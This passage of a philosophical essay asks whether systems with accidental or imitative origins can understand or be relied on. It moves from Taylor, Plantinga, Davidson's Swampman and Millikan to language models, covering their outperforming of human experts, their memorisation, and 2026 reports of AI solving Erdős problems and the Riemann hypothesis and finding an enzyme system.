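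Dembski can still ask why the laws of physics make fitness surfaces smooth. Felsenstein and English say this is a question for cosmologists, since evolutionary biologists study what happens in a universe that already has those laws. One contributor to Roy's thread suggested that Dembski's argument is about the fine-tuning of the universe, not evolution. Hume's speakers had already reached a similar point. Cleanthes, who defends design, refuses to explain where the designer's reason came from, because every explanation has to stop somewhere. Philo replies that he is equally entitled to stop at generation.

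Suppose Dembski is right and the laws have a designer. That designer might have worked out every lens in advance, as Block's programmers wrote out every reply, or might have set up the laws and left the rest to selection, like Ashby's stoker shovelling coal. The theorem is consistent with both. In the second case, nobody would have designed the fish's lens itself, only the laws that made it possible.

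## Stones on a hillside and a duplicate made by lightning: understanding from accidents

The American philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Metaphysics*, first published in 1963, that nobody can consistently believe that eyes and brains arose without a designer and also trust them. His argument, which *Excerpts from Metaphysics* (Taylor, 1974) reprints from the second edition, starts with a passenger on a train. She looks out and sees white stones on a hillside that spell THE BRITISH RAILWAYS WELCOMES YOU TO WALES.

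She would naturally assume that somebody had arranged the stones. Taylor pointed out that she couldn't prove it from the pattern alone, because they might have rolled down the hill one by one over the centuries and happened to stop there. But if the stones are her only reason for concluding that she is entering Wales, she can't reasonably also believe that they got there by accident. In another of his examples, a scholar reads the scratches on a stone as a record that a man called Kimon died there fighting the Persians. If a volcano made the scratches, they are no reason to believe that Kimon existed.

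By "accidentally", Taylor meant through ordinary, purposeless natural forces, including natural selection as well as sheer chance. He thought we rely on our senses much as the passenger relies on the stones. When we see a tree outside, we take this as a good reason to believe it is there, without examining our eyes to work out that it must be. If our senses had a purposeless origin, Taylor argued, it would be just as irrational to treat them as a guide to anything beyond themselves.

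Feser (2022), a sympathetic reader, stresses that Taylor's argument is not a variation on Paley's. Paley reasoned from the structure of the eye to a designer. Taylor granted that the structure proves nothing, but thought that trusting our eyes commits us to a purpose behind them. He added that the argument has little to do with religion, since it implies almost nothing about what the purposeful being is like.

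### What makes the stones evidence

The message is longer than the weasel program's target phrase, so the chance that rolling stones would spell it out is tiny. That chance is the same on both sides of the border, so an accidental message gives the passenger no evidence about where she is. But railway staff are much more likely to put such a message in Wales than in England. If they are 99 times as likely to do so, and she had thought she was equally likely to be in either country, she should now be 99 percent sure that she is in Wales.

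The stones, then, are evidence of where the hill is only if their arrangement depends on its location. Purpose can produce that dependence, but it isn't necessary. A narrow tree ring is evidence of a dry summer, though no one intended it to be. Purpose isn't enough either, because a prankster could lay out the same words in Shropshire, on the English side of the border.

Taylor allowed that accidental marks can be evidence of things causally connected with them, as tree rings are of dry summers. But this exception seems to cover the senses too, because the tree outside affects my eyes. Taylor would say that I don't infer that the tree is there from the state of my eyes, the way I infer a dry summer from a ring. That is true, but whether a guide is reliable doesn't depend on whether its user reasons about it.

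The main reply to Taylor is that natural selection, unlike chance, ties the senses to the world. Suppose half the animals in a population flee from 90 percent of attacks because their eyes respond to predators. The other half flee at random and escape 50 percent of attacks. Any animal that fails to flee dies. After every animal has faced ten attacks, the survivors with good eyes outnumber the other survivors by about 357 to 1. Nobody intended this result, but a survivor's alarm is now fairly good evidence of a predator.

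Taylor considered a version of this reply. He imagined that obstacles on the ground might preserve the stones' pattern once it had formed, and said the pattern would still not be evidence of anything unconnected with the stones. He was right about the obstacles, because they would preserve the pattern just as well in England. Predators are different because they remove animals whose alarms don't respond to them.

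He also objected that people can discover far more than they need to know to survive. Astronomers have done so, but they use telescopes, check one another's measurements and start from results that earlier astronomers recorded in books, so they don't rely on their eyesight alone. This explanation assumes that people's basic faculties are reasonably reliable, which the philosopher Alvin Plantinga questioned.

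### Plantinga's probabilities

Plantinga first published his argument in 1991. Its starting point is that selection rewards behaviour, whatever the animal believes. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, uses N for naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, and E for the claim that we evolved in the way current theory describes. R is the claim that our faculties are reliable, meaning that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. The argument runs:

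1. The probability of R, given N and E, is either low or impossible to estimate.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E, and sees this, has a reason to give up R.
3. That is also a reason to give up every belief his faculties have produced, including N and E.
4. So nobody who understands the argument can rationally accept N and E together.

Plantinga was not attacking evolution itself, which he thought God might have guided.

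To support the first step, he imagined a prehistoric man called Paul who runs away from a tiger. Paul might run because he thinks the tiger is dangerous. But he might also want to pet it and believe that running away is the best way to do so, or he might take its appearance as the starting signal for a race. His beliefs could even be systematically false. If he thought that every plant and animal was a witch, he could still do very well by avoiding the tiger-witches and eating the berry-witches.

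Plantinga also doubted that what a belief says has any effect on what people do. If a belief is a structure in the brain, its electrical and chemical properties move the muscles, and he thought they would move them in the same way if the structure had meant something else. He gave this possibility a probability of 0.7, and put the chance of reliable faculties at 0.2 if it is true and 0.9 if it isn't. That gives

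P(R | N and E) = (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.41

He called an exact calculation laughable and offered the figures only as rough estimates. In a note, he tried other values and got 0.44 and 0.55. The second is above one half, so whether the probability is "low" depends a good deal on the guesses. But he thought the argument would work even if nobody could estimate the probability. If you learned that your thermometer came from a factory whose owner hated technology and sabotaged some of the instruments, you wouldn't trust it, even if you had no idea how many were affected.

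According to the reply about selection, a belief that helped our ancestors survive probably did so because it was true. Plantinga countered that the belief's physical properties caused the useful behaviour, and would have done so whether the belief was true or false. He therefore gave each belief a probability of one half of being true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three-quarters of them are true is then less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

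That number is tiny mostly because the calculation assumes the beliefs are independent. Someone who tosses 1,000 coins will almost never get 750 heads, but beliefs that come from the same pair of eyes aren't independent the way coin tosses are. If Paul sees accurately where one tree is, he probably sees accurately where the next one is too. If all 1,000 beliefs had to be either true together or false together, the chance that his faculties were reliable would be one half.

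The figure of one half is also doubtful, because it rests on the assumption that what a brain state means is unrelated to what triggers it. If a state means "tiger" partly because it responded to tigers and made Paul's ancestors run, then whether it is true is connected to whether it is useful. Plantinga knew of such theories but thought even Dretske's, which he considered one of the most promising, had failed.

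He was right that selection doesn't favor truth as such. Suppose that fleeing uses one unit of an animal's energy, and staying when there is a tiger does harm equal to losing 100 units. The animal should then flee whenever the chance of a tiger is above 1 in 100, so a well-adapted animal might be wrong about the tiger nearly 99 out of every 100 times it flees. But it would flee badly if it were wrong that often about where the trees were.

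Plantinga also had an earlier, "preliminary" argument that N and E are probably not both true. In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, Fitelson and Sober (1998) held that both this argument and the main one contain serious errors. Plantinga conceded that in the preliminary argument he had confused the probability of R by itself with its probability given everything else we know, but he maintained that the main argument was unaffected.

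Plantinga objected to answering the main argument by testing our faculties, because we would have to use the same faculties to run the test and read the results, which is like asking a man whether he is honest. This is a fair point, but a person who believes that God made his faculties reliable is using those faculties too. Plantinga thought such a person had no comparable reason to doubt them, so the argument still depends on showing that evolution without God gives us such a reason.

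### Swampman

Taylor and Plantinga asked whether creatures with a purposeless origin have reason to trust their thoughts. Donald Davidson imagined a creature whose origin might leave it with no thoughts at all. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), he supposed that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" goes home, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

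Davidson insisted that there is one. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, or remember the house. He doesn't mean "house" by the sound "house", since he never learned the word. Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts.

The claim about memory is easy to accept. If a stranger had a vivid impression of your wedding but hadn't been there, we wouldn't say that he remembered it. The claim about thoughts relies on the more disputed view that what a thought is about depends partly on what caused it. Putnam had argued for something similar by imagining a planet where what people call "water" looks just like ours but is a different substance. A woman who learned the word there means that substance by it, even if nothing in her head distinguishes her from a woman on Earth. Swampman didn't learn the word from any substance,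 so on this view he has even less claim than either woman to mean one by it.

In a footnote, Davidson said he was not suggesting that something made by accident could never think, only that Swampman would need time to build up a history of dealings with the world.

### Millikan and her opponents

The philosopher Ruth Millikan had imagined an accidental double in 1984 and also denied that it would have beliefs, fears or hopes. In *On Swampkinds*, she explained how her reason differed from Davidson's. He was concerned with Swampman's lack of a personal history, while she was more concerned with his lack of an evolutionary one.

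On Millikan's theory, natural selection gives brain states their content, much as it gives hearts the function of pumping blood. The state that makes the frog in Fodor's example snap at a fly means roughly "food here", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors when there was food. So the state is false when the frog snaps at a lead pellet.

Swampman has no ancestors, so no part of his brain has a function that it could perform well or badly. Millikan wrote that if his brain makes good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking. She argued that because nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, he "thinks neither truly nor falsely", and so doesn't think at all. On Davidson's view he could come to have thoughts over time, but apparently not on Millikan's, because she held that a personal history can fix what thoughts refer to only if there is an evolutionary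 history behind it.

People who judge a system by what is inside it now should reach the opposite verdict. Searle held that meanings are in the head and that brains cause thoughts, so an exact copy of a working brain should cause thoughts too. Block thought his lookup machine would be mindless even if it had arisen by accident, because so little went on inside it. Swampman easily meets Block's standard, since everything that went on in Davidson goes on in him. Someone who judged by behaviour alone would credit both Swampman and the lookup machine with minds.

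A theory can also keep Millikan's idea that content depends on functions without making functions depend on history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Nanay's proposal that a trait's function is, roughly, whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's heart would then have the function of pumping as soon as he existed, and some of his brain states could have content. Critics have attacked this account of functions.

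A simpler suggestion is that Swampman's "apple" thoughts are about apples because apples would trigger them. Millikan asked under what conditions, since perfect imitations would trigger them too, and real apples might not if growers changed their shape and colour. We could dismiss these cases as abnormal, but she argued that we can learn what is normal for a particular person's thoughts only from history. She concluded that Swampman's present dispositions place no limits on what he refers to. This may be too strong, because we can know that daylight is a fair condition for looking at an apple even if we have trouble drawing an exact line between fair and unfair conditions.

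Sensations raise a further problem for historical theories. If Swampman has the same sensations as Davidson, a tomato will seem red to him, and that experience seems to be about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders can deny that he has the same sensations, or hold that sensations need not be about anything. Millikan and her ally Karen Neander also compared the case to water. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, though such water is impossible. Likewise, they argued, we can imagine Swampman with beliefs although he could not have any. This explains how our intuitions might mislead us, but only if history is essential to belief in the way that being H₂O is essential to water, which their opponents deny.

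### Dennett's doubts

Dennett distrusted the example itself. Stories like this one, he pointed out, imitate experiments by holding some things constant and reducing another, here history, to zero, but the result is only somebody's intuition. He asked whether an animal born to a cow would be a shark if it matched a shark atom for atom, and thought a biologist would take the question for a laboured joke. Physicists who found an object that attracted iron but lacked the internal structure of a magnet would, he thought, have more important things to worry about than what to call it. In the real world, anything that talks like Davidson has a brain and a past, and we have never needed words for something that talks like him but lacks either one.

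Millikan also recognised that the dispute might be merely verbal, like the one William James described over whether a man who circles a tree has "gone round" a squirrel that keeps the trunk between them. She thought it was not, because human psychology studies a species held together by a shared history, and Swampman doesn't belong to that species.

Dennett's doubts are a good reason not to treat anyone's first reaction to Swampman as a discovery about belief. They matter less if we only want to know whether one claim follows from another, because even an extremely improbable case can show that it doesn't.

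### Three things an origin might decide

Taylor's and Davidson's conclusions are easy to run together, because both start from an accident. But there are three different things that a system's origin might decide:

- whether it understands anything;
- whether we have reason to believe that it does, or to rely on it;
- what its states are about.

Taylor's argument is about our reasons for believing things. If the stones fell by accident, the passenger may still be entering Wales, but she can't learn this from them. Similarly, if Taylor was right about our senses, they could still be accurate, and we could still understand a great deal, without having any good reason to think so. We also can't use his argument to work out what anything means, because being about something is different from being good evidence of it. The prankster's sign in Shropshire is about Wales, even though it is a poor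 guide to where the train is. The tree ring isn't a message, but we can still learn about the weather from it.

Davidson's argument concerns what states are about, and it doesn't show that Swampman is unreliable. Suppose Davidson kept a spare key under a flowerpot, and Swampman makes the sounds "The key is under the flowerpot." If we know only that lightning assembled the speaker, those sounds are no better evidence of where the key is than stones arranged by accident. Once we know that he matches Davidson exactly, they are excellent evidence, whether or not he means anything by them. Millikan accepted inferences of this kind, saying that one could learn from Swampman that Davidson spoke French with an accent.

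Davidson's claim about meaning implies that Swampman understands nothing only if understanding requires states that are about something. That premise is plausible, but the accident in the swamp doesn't establish it. Showing that Swampman understood something also wouldn't tell us exactly what his thoughts were about. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses the suggestion that he might think of "a watery substance" even if he couldn't think of water. The paper rejects the argument for this suggestion, but the suggestion shows that someone can credit him with thoughts and still accept part of what Davidson said about their content.

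### A new problem for Swampman

Suppose that on his first afternoon Swampman drops some keys down a drain, a problem Davidson never faced. He looks through the grating, ties a magnet to a piece of string and pulls the keys up by their steel ring. If the ring had been brass, he would have bent some wire into a hook.

Swampman exists by accident, but getting the keys back isn't an accident, because he changes his method to suit the problem. Stones arranged by accident would spell the same message wherever the hill was. His solution isn't derived either, because nobody else thought of it and passed it on to him. Even Davidson contributed nothing, since the duplicate matched him only by coincidence. If a machine had scanned Davidson and built the duplicate, Davidson's years of learning would have been one source of the solution.

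If intelligence means performing well at tasks that call for it, Swampman is intelligent from the start. Millikan said that he is neither mentally quick nor mentally slow, because such words compare a creature with others of its biological group. But we could compare his speed at the drain with that of Davidson's colleagues, just as we can compare a chess program with human players.

If intelligence means having thought or reason, Davidson has to say that Swampman showed none that afternoon. Yet a few months later, after plenty of experience with keys and drains, Swampman might solve a similar problem by the same steps. It would be odd to call only the second solution intelligent, when the first lacked only a history connecting his brain states with particular things. We could avoid this by saying that intelligence doesn't require meaning, so that he could reason well even before his thoughts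 were about anything, or by taking his success as a sign that meaning doesn't require a history.

If Swampman is intelligent, he would also be a counterexample to the conservation principle, because the lightning and dead tree that produced him are not intelligent. Someone who bases the principle on experience can ignore him, since nobody expects to meet a Swampman. But Descartes thought it impossible, not just unlikely, for a thinking thing to come from causes that don't think. A defender who agrees with Descartes would have to deny that Swampman thinks, and Davidson would support this only at first. Later, the defender could say that Swampman had learned to think from the people around him, but no intelligence would have made the brain they taught.

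## Language models trained on human writing

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, starts with no abilities and gets them from an enormous record of how people have used words, whereas Swampman started with a working brain and no history of using words. Most of the writers are the model's sources rather than its makers, since they wrote their textbooks, letters and arguments without meaning to build a model.

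A language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict text. It reads text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to make the token that really came next more probable, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. Raising the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" from one quarter to one half, for example, cuts the model's error from two bits to one. Developers then train the model on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings of its replies. They also set it tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums, proofs and computer code, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

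Prediction alone seems to impose a ceiling. A model that perfectly imitated mediocre chess players would blunder as often as they do.

### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that something like the conservation principle holds for pure imitation. They considered several experts who are equally likely to answer any question, and a model that learns exactly how often each answer occurs. If the model then picks answers at random with those frequencies, its average score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

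The model can exceed this limit by always giving the most probable answer. Suppose three experts are each right two times in three on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 8 cases out of 27 and exactly two are right in another 12, so a model that gives the majority's answer is right in 20 of 27, or 74 percent. A model that imitated one of them at random would be right only 67 percent of the time. With 101 such experts, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand questions. But if they all learned from the same faulty textbook, the majority would repeat its mistakes, like the people Babbage warned about who worked from the same tables.

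A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks its most probable answer. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.1, probabilities of 60 and 40 percent for two possible moves become about 98 and 2 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on games from the chess website Lichess, written out as text. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They never gave the models the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. They then rated each model by its results in 300 games against three of Stockfish's weaker settings. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

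At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, where they imitated those players faithfully, they did not exceed them. The third model did not exceed the players it had learned from even at a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' choices vary less, so there is less error to average out. Removing random mistakes may raise a player rated 1000 to roughly 1500, but it would not raise a player rated 1500 to 2000. Moves in common positions did vary less in the data from stronger players, which fits this explanation, though it rests on only three models.

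Lichess gives every newcomer a rating of 1500, so none of these models was an exceptionally strong player. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions, where the model avoided a blunder that some of the players would have made. Zhang and colleagues warned that this is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. In the idealised version of their argument, the model plays the move that the players it learned from would have chosen by vote, so it can play better than any one of them but not better than all of them voting together.

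### Knowledge that no one person holds

A model can also gain by combining what different people know. Suppose a test has equal numbers of chemistry and law questions, each with four options. A chemist who guesses at law will score 62.5 percent on average, and so will a lawyer who guesses at chemistry. If a model learns from equal numbers of answers from each, the correct option on a chemistry question gets 62.5 percent of the answers, because the chemist is always right and the lawyer is right a quarter of the time. Each of the other options gets 12.5 percent. The same split occurs on law questions, so a model that always picks the most common answer gets every question right.

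Zhang and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, but it depends on the non-experts guessing at random. If the lawyers all share a popular misconception about chemistry and outnumber the chemists, their wrong answer will outweigh the chemists' correct one.

In the cases so far, somebody already knew the correct answer. A more interesting possibility is that a model could combine facts from separate sources and reach a conclusion that nobody had drawn. People have done this without language models. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported abnormally thick blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other. Without doing any experiments, Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients.

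In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang, Malach and Saphra distinguished three ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from: averaging out their errors, picking the right expert for each question, and generalising to questions that no expert could answer. They trained models on text from simulated experts who each knew part of an artificial network of facts, and found that the variety of the experts mattered to all three.

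Like AlphaZero, however, a language model can have information without having worked out what follows from it. To study "two-hop" questions, which require combining two facts, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) taught models pairs of invented facts, such as who someone is married to and where the spouse was born. The models usually failed when they had to name the spouse's birthplace immediately, but they could answer if they first wrote down who the spouse was.

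### Learning from checked results

In the last stage of training, a program contributes some of the selection by checking the model's answers. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of sixteen, and the checker picks out that attempt, the checker has made a four-bit selection. Ashby's chess player learned from the results of its games in the same way. The checker doesn't need to be given a solution, so it can reward a proof that no human has written.

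This kind of training can't reward a success that never happens, though. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued in 2025 that it mostly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find occasionally. Their trained models did better than the originals on the first attempt, but when both had hundreds of attempts, the originals solved as many problems or more. Later that year, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reported that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions to some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. Both groups used models much weaker than current ones, so their results don't establish how far the training can go.

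The first finding is also less discouraging than it sounds. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. By the Tsinghua measure, it can already solve the problem. But someone who can't tell which attempts are correct would get very little from them. Raising the chance from 1 percent to 50 percent makes a solution usable, even if the model could in principle have written the same solution before.

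### What a model stores

Language models also memorise some of their training text, so an impressive answer may only repeat that text. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book.

The model can't have memorised most of the text it was trained on. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models of this general type can memorise about 3.6 bits for each adjustable number. A model with eight billion such numbers could therefore hold about 3.6 billion bytes, or 3.6 billion characters of plain text. Meta trained its model of that size on some 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 trillion characters, which is more than 16,000 times as much. Compressing the text would narrow the gap, but not nearly enough. A model tends to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, such as famous books, and to keep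 only general patterns from the rest.

A language model's brilliant answer to an old question is weak evidence that it is intelligent, because it may have learned the answer from something already published. Unsolved problems are a much better test.

### Cultural technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that people should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents in the making. In "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", they compared these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A model summarises an enormous amount of human writing and makes it available in a new form, so on this view asking how intelligent it is would be a little like asking how intelligent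 a library is.

This is close to Gregory's view of scissors and logarithm tables, and the first two mechanisms fit it well. The chess models condensed the play of thousands of people, and a model that can answer questions about both chemistry and law resembles a well-organised reference library. Accepting the comparison doesn't require accepting the conservation principle, because a cultural technology can produce information that none of its users had. A market price, for example, can reflect both a frost in Brazil and a strike in Rotterdam even if no trader knows about both.

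The third mechanism fits the comparison with a library less well. A library contains only what people have put into it, so a reader who wants a proof that isn't there has to find one herself. If a model can find the proof, it seems to be doing the reader's work as well as the library's. In 2025 defenders of the comparison could still argue that models had found few such proofs for problems that mattered to mathematicians, but this became much harder to argue in 2026.

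### Open problems

OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had found a counterexample to a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős thought that for large collections, the number of pairs could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points.

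OpenAI disclosed little about how many problems it had tried or how much it had spent. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, gives results from a more open test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 still unsolved, looking for the most interesting and difficult. Epoch, a research institute that measures AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but no internet access.

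The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that a computer can check step by step. Epoch accepted a proof only if a separate program confirmed that it proved exactly the required statement. No solution to any of the problems was known in August, so the models could not have memorised one.

Four of the models, including two versions of Claude, solved nothing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. In further attempts with larger budgets, it solved three more, making five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed.

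One of the five, the first problem in Bloom's catalogue, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two groups have the same total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in two of its four attempts.

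By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists every solution by anyone, with or without AI, so 17 does not measure the models' performance. Even so, the low success rate from September was out of date within two months.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros have a real part of one half. If this is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible.

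In August Anthropic had announced a lesser result about the zeta function, and Scientific American had commented that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. In November Alpöge published a four-page note and a 17-million-line proof in Lean, but no paper explaining the proof.

The day after his announcement, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for confidence. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two tools had confirmed that the code proved that statement and not a slightly different one, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

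Having one computer check another's work need not be circular. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean's checker, unlike a language model, is a small program that applies fixed logical rules. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

Alpöge first claimed the written proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, and later said this was a joke. On 25 November his colleague Luke Sernau and others used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Mathematicians outside Anthropic have also checked the short version with software.

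They have not yet checked that they understand it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step outline by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. As a simple example of how these properties conflict, the only whole number between −999 and 999 that is divisible by 1,000 is 0. There are also explanations more than a thousand pages long, but AI systems helped write them, and no independent mathematician had reviewed the whole argument by the start of December.

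The Lean check leaves no serious doubt that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show who found the proof. The evidence for that comes mostly from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He described months of joint work in which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he credited Claude with a specific choice in one of the constructions and admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. If his account is right, he couldn't have produced the proof alone, though Claude might also have needed him.

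Epoch's five solutions are smaller achievements but better evidence on this point, because nobody helped the model during its attempts. They also make it hard to argue that the library comparison fully describes a model. All five models had a literal library, but only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems with it.

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans could reply that people chose the problems, wrote the papers and built Lean, and that the results will matter only when people use them. This is all true, and a good reason to keep calling the models a cultural technology. But most of it is equally true of a human mathematician, who also inherits problems, a library and standards of proof. Calling the models a cultural technology explains where their materials came from, but not the hours of work it took to get from those materials to the proof.

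### Who found the enzyme?

Credit is harder to assign when somebody may already have known the answer. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which read RNA and make matching DNA. About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents that could plan and run their own searches, spent 21 hours on a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent found a string of short repeated sequences beside two genes, one for an unusual reverse transcriptase and one of unknown purpose.

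The arrangement looks a little like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports nobody yet knows what the new system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the biologist Aaron Engelhart said the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

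A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had used Claude regularly for the past three years. Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system. According to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which The Irish Times reprinted from *The New York Times*, reporters reviewed his messages and figures, which seemed to support his account of how much he had used Claude. Another scientist, Seth Shipman, said he had been discussing the enzymes with Mestre's group for years.

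The contributions, as far as the public record goes, were these:

| Who | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Earlier researchers | The DNA database, and a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA in microbes infected by these viruses |
| Mestre and his colleagues | Finding the enzymes in 2022 and, by their account, the RNA array over a year before Anthropic's announcement |
| Anthropic's scientists | The instructions, five example enzymes and the laboratory experiments |
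| Claude's agents | Search software, the choice of candidates and the report of the repeated pattern; by Anthropic's account, also the idea of consulting the 2022 experiment |

Block's test is whether somebody else thought of this answer earlier, and whether the system gave it because they did. The first condition is apparently met. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that the enzyme was already known and claims only the discovery of the array and protein beside it. Mestre says his group had found those too.

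Nobody has settled whether Mestre's work was used. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. Mestre admits that he can't be sure, and that coincidences happen in a field where people do similar things. He is suspicious because the system is rare, its RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequences, and the agents turned to the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed.

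These are reasons to investigate, but they don't show that Claude copied him. The pattern was in the database, so a thorough search could have found it, and a search for evidence of RNA in these viruses would naturally lead to the experiment that had measured it. Claude could also have learned about these enzymes without access to private conversations. A company Mestre advised filed a patent application covering them in 2023. Such applications normally become public after about eighteen months, so this one could have been in Claude's training text, though it may not have described the array.

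Even if something did leak, Claude might deserve part of the credit. Picking one gene from 200,000 takes about 17.6 bits of information. If Claude had learned that this type of virus was worth examining, and 1 percent of the candidates came from such viruses, that hint would have supplied 6.6 bits and left 11 for the agents to find. If it had learned Mestre's description of the array, the agents would have had almost nothing left to discover.

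Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a version of Claude whose training data ended before Mestre's group identified the array. If that version also found the array, it could not have learned of it from them. The full record of the agents' work would also help, since it should show whether the agent that noticed the repeats was working through the data or went straight to the repeats.

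Mestre made the finding first, whether or not the agents worked independently. If they did, the finding was also their own for the purposes of Block's test.

### Whose words are they?

All written sentences have derived intentionality, which means they get their meaning from the people who use the language. This is true of both a sentence in a novel and a sentence Claude produces. People disagree about whether anything in the model also means what the sentence says, as the novelist does.

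Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. Eventually the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what to do with the sticks she has. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't help.

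This forecast has turned out badly, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about bears and give sensible advice. But the argument doesn't really depend on bad advice. In the first stage of training, a model's score improves when it predicts "rain" and "rain" was the next word, whether or not it was raining anywhere. This is quite different from a person writing "rain" after looking out of the window. On a theory like Dretske's or Millikan's, a state's content comes from the function it acquired, so the model's "rain" state would have the function of predicting a word, and no function that involves the weather.

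The case for the other side starts from the fact that people can talk about something while knowing very little about it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), used the example of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Many people believe only that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had discovered first. Their belief is false, but it is still about Peano, because they got his name through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. The words in a model's training text belong to such chains too. If that connection is enough for people who never met Peano to refer to him, it may be enough for a model.

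A pattern the wind makes in the sand doesn't refer to Peano even if it spells his name. To refer to him, a speaker who learns the name normally has to intend to use it for the same person as the people she learned it from. Someone who thinks a language model does refer to Peano can point out that if we correct it about the axioms, it goes on talking about him and drops the false claim, as a person would. A critic will say that a good predictor of people's replies would do the same.

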